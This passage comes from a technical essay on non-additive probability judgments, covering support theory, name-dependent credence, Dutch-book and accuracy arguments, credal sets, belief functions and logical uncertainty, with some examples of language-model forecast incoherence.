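| Typical example (tarantulas) | 57.3 |
| Atypical example (horses) | 44.6 |

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples of an event did not change its estimated probability, but listing atypical ones lowered it. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

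Their explanation is that people judge a category by the few examples that come to mind, and that examples in the question displace better ones. The example has to be part of the question to have this effect. When students memorised a list containing "horses" beforehand, their average was 55.0, close to the figure with no example.

People may have taken "horses or some other types of pets" to mean a narrower category. If so, they were judging a different event, and their credences could still be extensional. The researchers tried to prevent this reading by stating the alternative in every version ("as opposed to loving all pets"). Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai took the same precaution in experiments with 1,115 people, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. Overall, probability judgments were higher when the examples were varied (Warsaw, Marseilles,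 Helsinki) than when they were alike (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague), although both descriptions ended with "or some other European city".

These results contradict the first inequality, s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂), but the ratio formula can still hold. As one repair, Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support of the examples they consider instead of adding it, so a weak example lowers the support for the whole description. Averaging would also explain why, in an earlier experiment, people found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor".

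Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found that under some conditions people's probability judgments for a complete set of exclusive possibilities summed to less than 1, even when there were only two. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory. If people compare A with B, the ratio formula makes the two judgments sum to 1 whatever the supports are. It can fit a lower total only if people compared each statement with a vague rival such as "that isn't so" and found more support for the vague rival than for the specific statement it stood for, which is the reverse of what the theory assumes about vague descriptions. Macchi and colleagues explain totals both above and below 1 by differences in how people gather supporting evidence and by less attention to whatever the question does not ask about. Their account still bases probability judgments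 on judgments of evidence, but it drops the assumption that people compare the possibilities even-handedly.

### Two names for one thing

Tversky and Koehler did not think these judgments were rational. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) quotes them calling the requirement to be extensional "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable". Some philosophers disagree that it is normatively unassailable, because a careful thinker may not know that two names refer to the same thing.

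Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, bases an example on Robert Louis Stevenson's story of Jekyll and Hyde. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P, and that 1 in 10 people with P have schizophrenia. Among people with both P and Q, 9 in 10 do. Utterson then sees that Mr Hyde has Q, but does not know that Jekyll is Hyde. If credence attached to the person regardless of name, "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" would be the same proposition, and Bayes' rule would require Utterson to raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9, even though he has no evidence that would justify the increase.

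Detective work also requires credence to depend on how an event is described. "Wanda Tinasky" was the pseudonym of someone who wrote comic letters to Californian newspapers in the 1980s. Chalmers imagines that the scholar Don Foster had narrowed the candidates to Thomas Pynchon and an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins, and had a credence of 0.5 in each. Comparing the texts then raised Foster's credence in Hawkins to 0.99. But if Tinasky is Hawkins, and credence doesn't depend on which name is used, "Tinasky is Hawkins" means only that Hawkins is Hawkins, and Foster should have been certain of it from the start.

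Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would need evidence to learn that Jekyll is Hyde, so Utterson could not have worked it out by thinking alone. This weakens the reply that Utterson and Foster are just not ideal reasoners, which compares them to someone who has not noticed that a complicated statement is a logical truth.

In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, Mahtani (2024) generalises the point. Tom may have a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is, if he doesn't know they are the same man. Mahtani concludes that a statement about someone's credence depends on the names it uses, and traces the effects on other principles. For example, Tom might defer to Orwell's opinions but not to Blair's. On this view, we must give up either the usual reading of events as sets of possible worlds or the usual account of what names contribute to them.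 In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers attaches credence to sets of scenarios that are possible as far as the thinker can tell.

Additivity can stay. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, builds "worlds" from any combination of sentences that the thinker has not been able to rule out. If Tom's credences are 0.8 for Orwell and 0.1 for Blair, they could come from this distribution:

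| World, as far as Tom can tell | Credence |
|---|---|
| Orwell and Blair are both writers | 0.1 |
| Orwell is a writer and Blair is not | 0.7 |
| Blair is a writer and Orwell is not | 0 |
| Neither is a writer | 0.2 |

The second world is impossible, but Tom's credences are an ordinary additive probability over the four. Naming cases therefore justify different numbers for what is in fact one event, and give no reason to abandon additivity. (Mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved can get the same treatment.)

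The judgments about the heart attack still count as errors under this method. The two longest survival times received credences of 55 and 69 per cent, which sum to 124. A doctor with those credences could fit them to an additive distribution only by treating as possible a world in which the patient both dies within ten years and lives for more than ten, which any doctor would rule out at once. List would likewise want to forbid different credences for "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", because anyone who understands both sentences can see that they are equivalent.

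### Choosing from a list

Ahn and Ergin turn support theory into a theory of choice. In their opening example, an insurance policy that covers "surgery" provides the same cover as one that covers "laminotomy and other surgeries", but a customer may pay more for the second because it mentions an operation they had not thought of.

In their model, partition-dependent expected utility, a reasoner has a weight ν(E) for every event E. When a description divides the possibilities into E₁, …, Eₙ, the reasoner's credence in each is its share of the total weight,

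$$\mu(E_i) = \frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1) + \dots + \nu(E_n)},$$

and the reasoner picks the option with the highest expected utility. Within any one list, these credences are additive and the reasoner is a perfectly ordinary maximiser. Trouble starts when the list changes.

Let A, B and C have weights 5, 3 and 2, and let "B or C" have weight 3 when the list does not separate them. The technician can choose among three contracts, and compares any two using the shortest list that can express the payments of both.

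| Contract | Pays if A | Pays if B | Pays if C | Value on the list "A; B or C" | Value on the list "A; B; C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level bet | 0 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Uneven bet | 0 | 100 | 99 | cannot be expressed | 49.8 |
| Certain 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The technician needs only the short list to compare the certain 45 with the level bet, and so prefers the 45. Any comparison with the uneven bet requires the long list, and with that list the technician prefers the level bet to the uneven bet and the uneven bet to the 45, so the three preferences form a cycle.

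This model gives up Partition Independence, the axiom that a preference between two options does not depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Giving it up leads to cycles of preference, since Ahn and Ergin prove that if a reasoner satisfies the other standard axioms and has no such cycles, its preferences do not depend on the description. Ahn and Ergin keep Savage's sure-thing principle, which people violate when they make the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem.

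A reasoner could avoid cycles by pricing each contract on its own shortest list. It would then value the level bet at 37.5 and the uneven bet at 49.8, even though the level bet never pays less. Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, describes the same choice in general terms. If beliefs depend on the option being evaluated, the reasoner violates monotonicity (an option that is at least as good in every case must not rank lower). If they depend on the pair being compared, the reasoner violates transitivity.

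The model can also represent how well someone knows a subject. Suppose a person thinks each day equally likely to be the hottest of next week, but sets each event's weight halfway between its probability and 1. Sunday gets a credence of 0.38 when the list is "Sunday; some other day" and 0.14 when all seven days are listed. A person who relied only on the probabilities would say 0.14 both times. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment in which business students at Duke estimated graduates' salaries. The way the question divided the salary ranges affected their answers about Harvard law graduates much more than their answers about their own school.

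The model is attractive for a bounded reasoner mainly because it describes what happens when someone mentions a new hypothesis. A technician who has never thought of connectors may give "some other cause" a weight of 0.5. If a colleague mentions corroded connectors, the technician can add them to the list with a weight of 1 and leave A, B and C at 5, 3 and 2. Conditioning cannot add a hypothesis in this way. But the model does not determine the new weight, and someone still has to think of the hypothesis.

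### Does such a theory predict anything?

Support theory lets every description of an event have its own number, but it doesn't fit every set of answers, because it restricts the judgments built from those numbers. Suppose someone compares hypotheses two at a time and judges A twice as likely as C, and C three times as likely as B. The theory then requires them to judge A six times as likely as B, and using any other intermediate hypothesis in place of C must give the same figure.

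Even Ahn and Ergin's more general model excludes some patterns of credence. Suppose a device's fault has four possible causes, A to D, and a technician divides credence equally among the items of every list except "A or B; C or D", where the first item gets twice the credence of the second. No weights can produce this pattern, because equal credence on the other lists requires "A or B" to weigh the same as C, C the same as B, and B the same as "C or D". The two items on the exceptional list would then have equal weight, and so equal credence.

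Tests have supported the restrictions on comparisons. Tversky and Koehler asked people to rate the strength of professional basketball teams and, separately, to judge the probability that one team would beat another. Probabilities calculated from the ratings accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the judged probabilities. In a later basketball study, Craig Fox found that the odds multiplied as the theory requires. Both tests compared one named team with another and involved no unpacking, so they support the ratio formula but provide little evidence about the effect of wording.

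The restrictions on wording have done worse. The rule that unpacking never lowers a judgment failed for atypical examples. Ahn and Ergin's model also implies that adding items to a list doesn't change the odds between the existing ones, and the Stanford doctors' averages fit this prediction poorly. Since each doctor's probabilities had to sum to 100, the averages imply that ectopic pregnancy got about 19 per cent on the short list and 15 on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16, so its odds against ectopic pregnancy went from about 1.6 to 1 to nearly even. This is only suggestive, because the two lists went to different doctors and the averages may not reflect how individual doctors judged.

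Typicality is a more promising basis for prediction. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski predicted that atypical examples would lower judgments and typical ones would not, and they checked their choice of examples with separate ratings of typicality. A theory of this kind can predict the direction of a wording effect if someone first measures how typical the examples are and how much support each one has.

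## What Dutch-book arguments prove about non-additive beliefs

Credal sets, belief functions and description-dependent credences all break additivity. A classic argument holds that this makes a reasoner irrational, because it would accept a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look acceptable at the reasoner's stated odds but together lose money whatever happens. The theorem behind this argument is correct, but it applies only to reasoners that quote a single price for each event, which some non-additive reasoners don't do.

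### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the technician will buy or sell tickets at a price equal to their credence in the event. They quote 0.5 for cause A, 0.3 for cause B and 0.7 for "A or B", although additivity requires 0.8. A bettor sells the technician one ticket on A and one on B, and buys one ticket on "A or B".

| Actual cause | Bettor's gain from the prices | Bettor receives on "A or B" | Bettor pays out on A and B | Profit |
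|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the technician had quoted 0.9 for "A or B", the bettor would have made the opposite trades and again gained 0.1. The sure profit always equals the gap between the price of "A or B" and the sum of the prices of A and B, so it is zero only when the prices are additive.

Bruno de Finetti proved the general result in 1937. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it, the probabilities a reasoner gives to a finite collection of events allow no Dutch book if and only if some additive probability could have produced them. Andrews points out that this equivalence is useful in practice because a model whose answers pass this test cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

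One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the prices come from an additive probability, then each ticket's expected value under that probability equals its price, so any combination of trades has an expected profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

### The largest sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. The bettor buys $b_i$ tickets on event $i$, where a negative number means selling. The arbitrage profit is

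$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The bettor chooses the trades that earn the most in their worst outcome. Without the limit on the total number of tickets, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. Choosing the trades is a linear program, which computers solve quickly once someone has listed the outcomes, although that list can be impossibly long.

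In one of their examples, a language model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the whole range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range, for a sure profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

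The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the three probabilities additive, and no smaller change to each would close the gap. In general, the arbitrage profit equals

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_i \; |\pi(E_i) - p_i|,$$

where π ranges over all additive probabilities on the outcomes. This is the dual of the linear program, a second problem with the same answer.

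To see why they agree, suppose the bettor's opponent chooses a probability distribution π over outcomes instead of a single outcome. This does not help the opponent, because putting all the probability on the bettor's worst outcome is already optimal. By the minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the opponent chooses π first and the bettor responds. A bettor who knows π should put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under π, and expects to earn that difference. The opponent therefore picks the π that minimizes the largest difference. If the stated probabilities are incoherent, every π differs from them somewhere, so the bettor has a sure profit, which proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem.

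Adding events to the test can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only on the same events.

### From a sure loss to irrationality

The theorem by itself says nothing about rationality. The Dutch-book argument adds four premises:

1. A reasoner's credence in an event fixes its price for a ticket on that event.
2. The reasoner will both buy and sell at that price.
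3. If the reasoner would accept each of several bets, it would accept them all together.
4. A reasoner that would accept a sure loss is irrational.

The link between credence and price is weak for a reasoner that does not bet, or that suspects anyone offering a bet of knowing more than it does. Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody can trade on their models' forecasts, and treat the profit only as a measure of incoherence. A defender of the argument can reply that the technician's valuations are inconsistent even if nobody ever bets. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays, yet the technician values the pair at 0.8 and the single ticket at 0.7.

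That reply relies on the third premise, that two tickets are worth the sum of their separate prices. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, point out that similar assumptions would require anyone who accepts an even bet for 1 euro to accept it for a million. Small stakes avoid this problem, but some non-additive reasoners reject the premise at any stake. In the earlier example of two fair coins linked in an unknown way, a reasoner that uses Choquet expected utility values a ticket on heads at 0.5 for either coin, but values the two tickets together at only 0.5. It would therefore buy either ticket alone for 0.4 but refuse to buy both for 0.8.

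The last premise sets a demanding standard for bounded reasoners. A bettor who has factored 10403 can sell the technician a ticket on "10403 is prime" for 0.11. The ticket is worthless in every possible world, so the technician is certain to lose, but the bettor wins because they did a calculation that the technician had no time to do.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

A reasoner with a credal set rejects the second premise, because its buying price is the lower probability and its selling price the upper. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that if buying prices meet a few basic conditions, they form an additive probability exactly when every event's buying and selling prices are equal. Under those conditions, the prices obey the same inequalities as lower and upper probabilities, and when buying and selling prices are equal, both inequalities can hold only if the prices add up exactly.

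In the earlier credal set example, the technician's bounds were 0.40 to 0.70 for A, 0.18 to 0.36 for B, and 0.76 to 0.88 for "A or B". A bettor who tries the first trick sells the technician tickets on A and B for 0.58 and pays 0.88 for a ticket on "A or B", losing 0.30. In the opposite trades, the bettor pays 1.06 for tickets on A and B and receives 0.76 for a ticket on "A or B", again losing 0.30.

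Walley's general condition is that a set of bounds avoids sure loss exactly when at least one additive probability lies between the lower and upper bounds of every event. If such a probability exists, the reasoner never buys a ticket for more than its expected value under that probability and never sells one for less. The reasoner's expected gain is therefore at least zero, so it cannot lose in every outcome.

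The same numbers can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on whether the model would buy at those prices or only sell. The language model gave 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25 to the three causes. If it would buy at those prices, a bettor can sell it all three tickets for 1.15 and pay out only 1. If it would only sell, a bettor who buys all three tickets pays 1.15 and gets back 1.

A reasoner who uses intervals can still face a sure loss. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) defines this as a willingness to pay more for a collection of gambles than it can ever return. For example, a technician with buying prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C would pay 1.1 for tickets that together return exactly 1.

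Avoiding sure loss is also a weak requirement. Suppose the technician would pay 0.4 for a ticket on A but only 0.3 for one on "A or B". No bettor can make a sure profit from these two buying prices, although the second ticket never pays less than the first. A stricter condition, explained in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, rules out such prices by also testing combinations that include one bet against an event. Bounds meet this condition only if they are the exact lower probabilities of some credal set. The two conditions are equivalent when each event has a single price for buying and selling, according to *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018).

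The easiest way for a reasoner to avoid sure loss is to assign every uncertain event the interval from 0 to 1 and never trade. A Dutch-book test cannot detect that such a reasoner has learned nothing.

### Elga's two bets

A reasoner that declines bets too readily can miss a sure gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses this to argue against intervals. Let H be the statement that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose a reasoner's interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers it two bets, one right after the other. The first loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The reasoner knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will not change its opinion about H in between.

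| Choice | Expected value if H has probability 0.1 | Expected value if H has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First bet only | 12.5 | −5 |
| Second bet only | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Taking both bets guarantees 5 dollars. A reasoner with an exact credence always takes at least one, because the first is favourable if H has a probability below 0.6 and the second is favourable if it is above 0.4. But for a reasoner with the interval, some distributions in its set favour refusing the first bet and others favour refusing the second. If it judges each bet separately, rules such as E-admissibility and maximality permit it to refuse both. Elga finds refusing both plainly irrational, and concludes that perfectly rational reasoners have exact credences.

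Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. The reasoner would then value a ticket paying 100 dollars at exactly 45 dollars, a value as precise as the credence its evidence supposedly could not support. Another rule narrows the interval after each choice, so that refusing the first bet would leave 0.6 to 0.8. Elga objects that a person who could reasonably wear either a raincoat or a suede jacket would then become confident of rain just by putting on the raincoat.

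A third approach requires the second choice to fit the first, either because the reasoner has made a plan or because rationality applies to whole sequences of choices. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Taking the second bet has the same consequences for her whether or not she has already refused the first, so he thinks refusing the first cannot oblige her to take a second bet that she would otherwise be free to refuse.

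#### Replies to Elga

A reasoner that follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will not refuse both bets. If it has taken the first bet, it would take the second, because taking it guarantees 5 and refusing it leaves a worst case of −5. If it has refused the first bet, it would also refuse the second, which has a worst case of −7.5. Its first decision is therefore between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so it takes the first bet. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a worst-case reasoner never refuses both bets, whatever its interval, provided it knows that it will stay rational, keep its opinion about H and remember its first choice. He also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit refusing both bets under those conditions.

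In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that his argument does not rule out the worst-case rule. He points to the rule's other drawback, that a reasoner who follows it must sometimes pay to avoid information, as in the example of the linked coins.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) tries to defeat all replies of this kind with one objection. The replies work only if the reasoner can predict its own choice about the second bet, and she argues that the betting behaviour of someone with an imprecise credence is unstable and therefore unpredictable. This objection seems stronger against people than against a program with a fixed credal set and a fixed decision rule, since the program can calculate what it will do. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need to predict its own choice, because it chooses a whole policy in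 advance, and the policy of taking both bets has the best worst case.

Other philosophers defend the permissive rules. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about what makes a sequence of choices rational. Levi had already accepted that a reasoner may refuse both bets, because he thought a reasoner need not use the same distribution to choose in different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

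An engineer still has reason to avoid permissive decision rules, since a machine that may pass up a free 5 dollars is worse than one that will not. But the engineer can choose a better rule and keep credal sets, which are compatible with several rules. Elga's conclusion is also only about perfect rationality. He notes that his arguments do not count against theories of how a non-ideal agent should act on imprecise credences, and every bounded reasoner is non-ideal.

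### Bets that fit belief functions

Every belief function is the lower probability of some credal set, so a reasoner that uses beliefs as buying prices and plausibilities as selling prices avoids sure loss. Other lower probabilities avoid sure loss too, so this is not a reason to use belief functions in particular.

Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a betting scheme that does single them out, and *How to assess coherent beliefs* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) develops it further. The people settling a bet may learn only that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, and a ticket on an event pays only if that whole set is inside the event. For example, a ticket on A would pay if an inspection established that A was the cause, but not if it established only that the cause was A or B.

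In the warning-light example, the technician had a belief of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in "not A". If these were two-way prices and an inspection always revealed the cause, a bettor could buy both tickets for 0.7 and be certain to receive 1. Under Jaffray's scheme, the inspection might establish neither A nor "not A", and then neither ticket pays and the bettor loses 0.7.

The scheme uses a single price for buying and selling, and the prices that allow no Dutch book under it are exactly those that fit a belief function. In Dalkey's example, each cause has a price of 0 and each pair has a price of 0.5, and these prices do not fit a belief function. A bettor can sell the technician a ticket on each pair, for 1.5 in total, and get a ticket on each single cause from the technician for nothing.

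| What the inspection establishes | Bettor pays out on pairs | Bettor receives on single causes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular cause | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only that it is one of two causes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Jaffray's scheme works because it applies de Finetti's theorem to different outcomes, namely the things an inspection might establish. The technician's masses are an ordinary additive probability over these outcomes. Petturiti and Vantaggi show that if inspections always identify the cause, the scheme again requires ordinary additive credences. The scheme therefore justifies using belief functions to price bets on what the evidence will establish, but not bets on the cause itself.

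Kerkvliet and Meester instead start from one-way buying prices and add a condition that rules out everything except belief functions. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, Shafer (2010) treats a degree of belief as a judgment about betting offers rather than as an offer itself. The judgment is that no strategy for exploiting the offers will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. He argues that this interpretation also justifies Dempster's rule, which the usual one cannot do.

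Smets separated belief from betting. His reasoner stores a belief function and converts it into pignistic probabilities only when it has to act. Those probabilities are additive, so a bettor can't make a Dutch book against the reasoner as long as the list of causes stays the same. But splitting cause C into two kinds of fault lowered the price of A from 0.5 to 0.475, so a bettor who controls the list could buy a ticket on A at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

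### Bets across two wordings

The same trick works against description-dependent credences. The technician gave 0.4 to "something other than A" and 0.5 to "B or C". A bettor buys a ticket on the first description and sells one on the second. The payouts cancel, leaving a sure profit of 0.1, or 0.05 per unit staked.

The bettor can be sure of a profit only if they know that the two descriptions are equivalent. Tom's credences were 0.8 for "Orwell is a writer" and 0.1 for "Blair is a writer". Someone who knows that Orwell and Blair are the same man can buy the Blair ticket, sell the Orwell ticket and be sure of gaining 0.7. To a bettor who knows no more than Tom, the same trades seem to risk a loss of 0.3 if Orwell is a writer and Blair is not. The first bettor's profit comes from a fact about the world that Tom has not learned, so it does not show that Tom reasoned badly. The technician already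 knows that A, B and C are the only causes, so the same defence does not apply to them.

Dragonevskiy proves that training a language model to predict text can create this weakness even if the training succeeds perfectly. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 70 per cent of the time, and the second 30 per cent. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question, because the formal style suggests the first author, and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor who buys a ticket at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More data would not prevent this, because the predictor is already perfect.

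Dragonevskiy acknowledges that style is evidence about who wrote the training text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The Dutch book therefore shows that a good predictor of text can be a poor source of credences, not that the prediction is mistaken. Andrews similarly recommends that testers keep a model's role fixed throughout a test, since it is not clear that its answers in different roles should agree.

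### A bettor who can combine only a few statements

De Finetti's bettor can combine tickets on any number of statements, which may take more computation than any real bettor has. Dragonevskiy weakens the bettor by allowing only combinations of up to k logically related statements. The dual of the linear program then applies to each group separately, so the bettor's largest sure profit is the largest distance from coherence within any one group. If that profit is zero, the credences are locally coherent but may not be coherent as a whole.

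In Finger's example, a doctor is certain that every patient has at least two of three genes, but gives each gene a probability of only 0.6. Any three of these four credences fit some additive probability, so a bettor limited to three statements cannot guarantee a gain. A bettor who can use all four can, with tickets that each pay 1 if their statement is true. The bettor sells the doctor two tickets on "the next patient has at least two of the genes" for 2 in total, and buys a ticket on each gene for 1.8 in total. If the patient has at least two genes, the gene tickets pay at least the 2 that the bettor owes. If not, the bettor owes nothing. The bettor therefore gains at least 0.2, which is 0.04 per unit staked.

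Local coherence still limits how far credence can fall over a long argument. Suppose a reasoner starts from a statement with credence 0.99 and takes 20 deductive steps, each of which uses one further premise with credence 0.99. If its credences are coherent within every step, its doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of its doubts about the starting statement and the 20 premises, which is 0.21. Its credence in the conclusion must therefore be at least 0.79.

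For a bounded reasoner, this version of the argument asks for something achievable, since small groups of statements are quick to check. (Logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, limits the bettor's computing time instead of the number of statements.)

### Accuracy without betting

Another argument for additivity doesn't involve betting. Suppose each credence receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. De Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended this result from squared error to all continuous, strictly proper scoring rules, under which a reasoner expects the best score only by reporting its actual credences.

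For example, the technician's original credences for A, B and "A or B" were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The nearest coherent credences, measured by squared distance, are about 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733.

| Actual cause | Penalty for the original credences | Penalty for the coherent credences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.430 | 0.427 |
| B | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| C | 0.830 | 0.827 |

The improvement is small because the credences were nearly coherent. It happens in every outcome for a geometric reason. If each set of credences is a point in space, the coherent points form a convex shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. Dragonevskiy notes that the same proof works for local coherence, so a reasoner that corrects only small groups of statements can also improve its score in every outcome.

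The accuracy argument does not need the premises about prices, and it applies to a machine that never bets. But finding the better credences may require more computation than the reasoner has, and the argument does not show that every coherent set of credences is more accurate than every incoherent one. Someone who gives the true cause a probability of 0 may be coherent and still score much worse than the technician.

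The argument also depends on what counts as the truth. If the technician's beliefs of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in "not A" are forecasts of the cause, then 0.55 and 0.45 score better whether or not A is true. But if they are forecasts of what an inspection will establish, the correct values are both 0 when the inspection establishes nothing. The technician's beliefs then receive a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.505 for the additive pair. Petturiti and Vantaggi prove that under this kind of scoring, the forecasts that no rival beats in every case are exactly those that fit a belief function.

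For credal sets, it is hard to find any suitable score. Suppose a reasoner gives an event the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. If the penalty depends only on the midpoint, the width of the interval makes no difference. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth to the further end, it is 0.36 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not. An exact credence of 0.55 does better in both cases, with penalties of about 0.20 and 0.30, so this score always favours exact credences. If the distance is measured to the nearer end instead, the interval from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score, even though it gives no information about the event. The theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane implies that no formula with a single numerical score would make honest intervals strictly best. Until there is an agreed way to score intervals, the accuracy argument can't show that a reasoner with a credal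 set should replace it with a single probability.

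## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

The betting and accuracy arguments assume that a reasoner can tell which outcomes are possible, but in mathematics it often can't. It may have every fact it needs to answer a question and lack only the time to work it out. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity is already determined by logic or computation.

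*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with a computer that runs a familiar program. Someone may be unsure of the output because they did not see the input, which they can resolve by looking. They may also know the input and still be unsure, because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they have not done the calculation. They need to think, rather than look, to resolve this second kind of uncertainty.

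The number N = 1,022,117 equals 1009 × 1013, so additive probability requires a credence of 0 in "N is prime", as it did for 10403. Suppose a reasoner has tried every divisor up to 100, found none, and has no time to continue.

### A guess from the density of primes

Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 1,022,117 is about 13.84, so a random number of this size is prime with probability about 0.072.

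The failed divisions raise that figure. Half of all numbers survive division by 2, two thirds of those survive division by 3, four fifths of the rest survive division by 5, and so on through the 25 primes below 100. Mertens's formula estimates the fraction that survives them all:

$$\prod_{p \le 100}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right) \approx \frac{e^{-\gamma}}{\ln 100} \approx 0.122,$$

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Every prime of this size survives, so by Bayes' rule

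$$P(\text{prime} \mid \text{no divisor up to } 100) \approx \frac{0.072}{0.122} \approx 0.59.$$

Multiplying out the 25 fractions gives 0.60 instead, so the second decimal is not reliable.

The reasoner can also estimate what range a factor might fall in. If N is composite, it is a product of exactly two primes, because three primes above 100 would multiply to at least 101³, or 1,030,301, which is more than N. The smaller prime is at most 1,010. A prime p divides about one number in p, and the quotient N/p is prime about one time in ln(N/p). Adding up these chances for each range of p, and dividing by 0.122 as before, gives the following credences.

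| | After trying divisors up to 100 | After trying divisors up to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| N is prime | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Smaller prime factor between 101 and 499 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Smaller prime factor between 503 and 1009 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The last column is calculated by ordinary conditioning, which gives 0.59/(0.59 + 0.12) = 0.83. If the reasoner kept going, its credence in "prime" would pass 0.99 by 1,000 and drop to 0 at 1009. Its growing confidence would still have been reasonable, because nearly all numbers that survive that long are prime.

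### What each belief model gives at that point

Suppose again that the reasoner has stopped at 100. The table compares its credences under each model in three statements about N.

| Model | "Prime" | "Composite" | "A product of two four-digit primes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive probability with all of arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive guess | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Interval from the proofs found so far | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
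| Belief from the proofs found so far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description-dependent credence | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.001 |

The interval from 0 to 1 is correct but useless. The reasoner could report a narrower interval, such as 0.55 to 0.65, to show that it doubts the density estimate. That would exclude 0, the only value that arithmetic allows, so the interval would express a guess rather than a proven bound.

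The belief function in the table treats belief as provability, but counts only proofs that the reasoner has found. The reasoner has proved neither "prime" nor "composite", so both get a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. This has the clear advantage that nobody could mistake a guess for a proof. Just before the reasoner tries 1009, its additive guess is above 0.99 and wrong, but its belief in "prime" is still 0.

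The drawback appears when the reasoner has to act. Suppose someone offers it a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 if N is prime. A reasoner using the additive guess would buy it. A cautious reasoner that relies only on its proofs would decline this ticket and those for all similar numbers, missing an average gain of about 0.29 per ticket.

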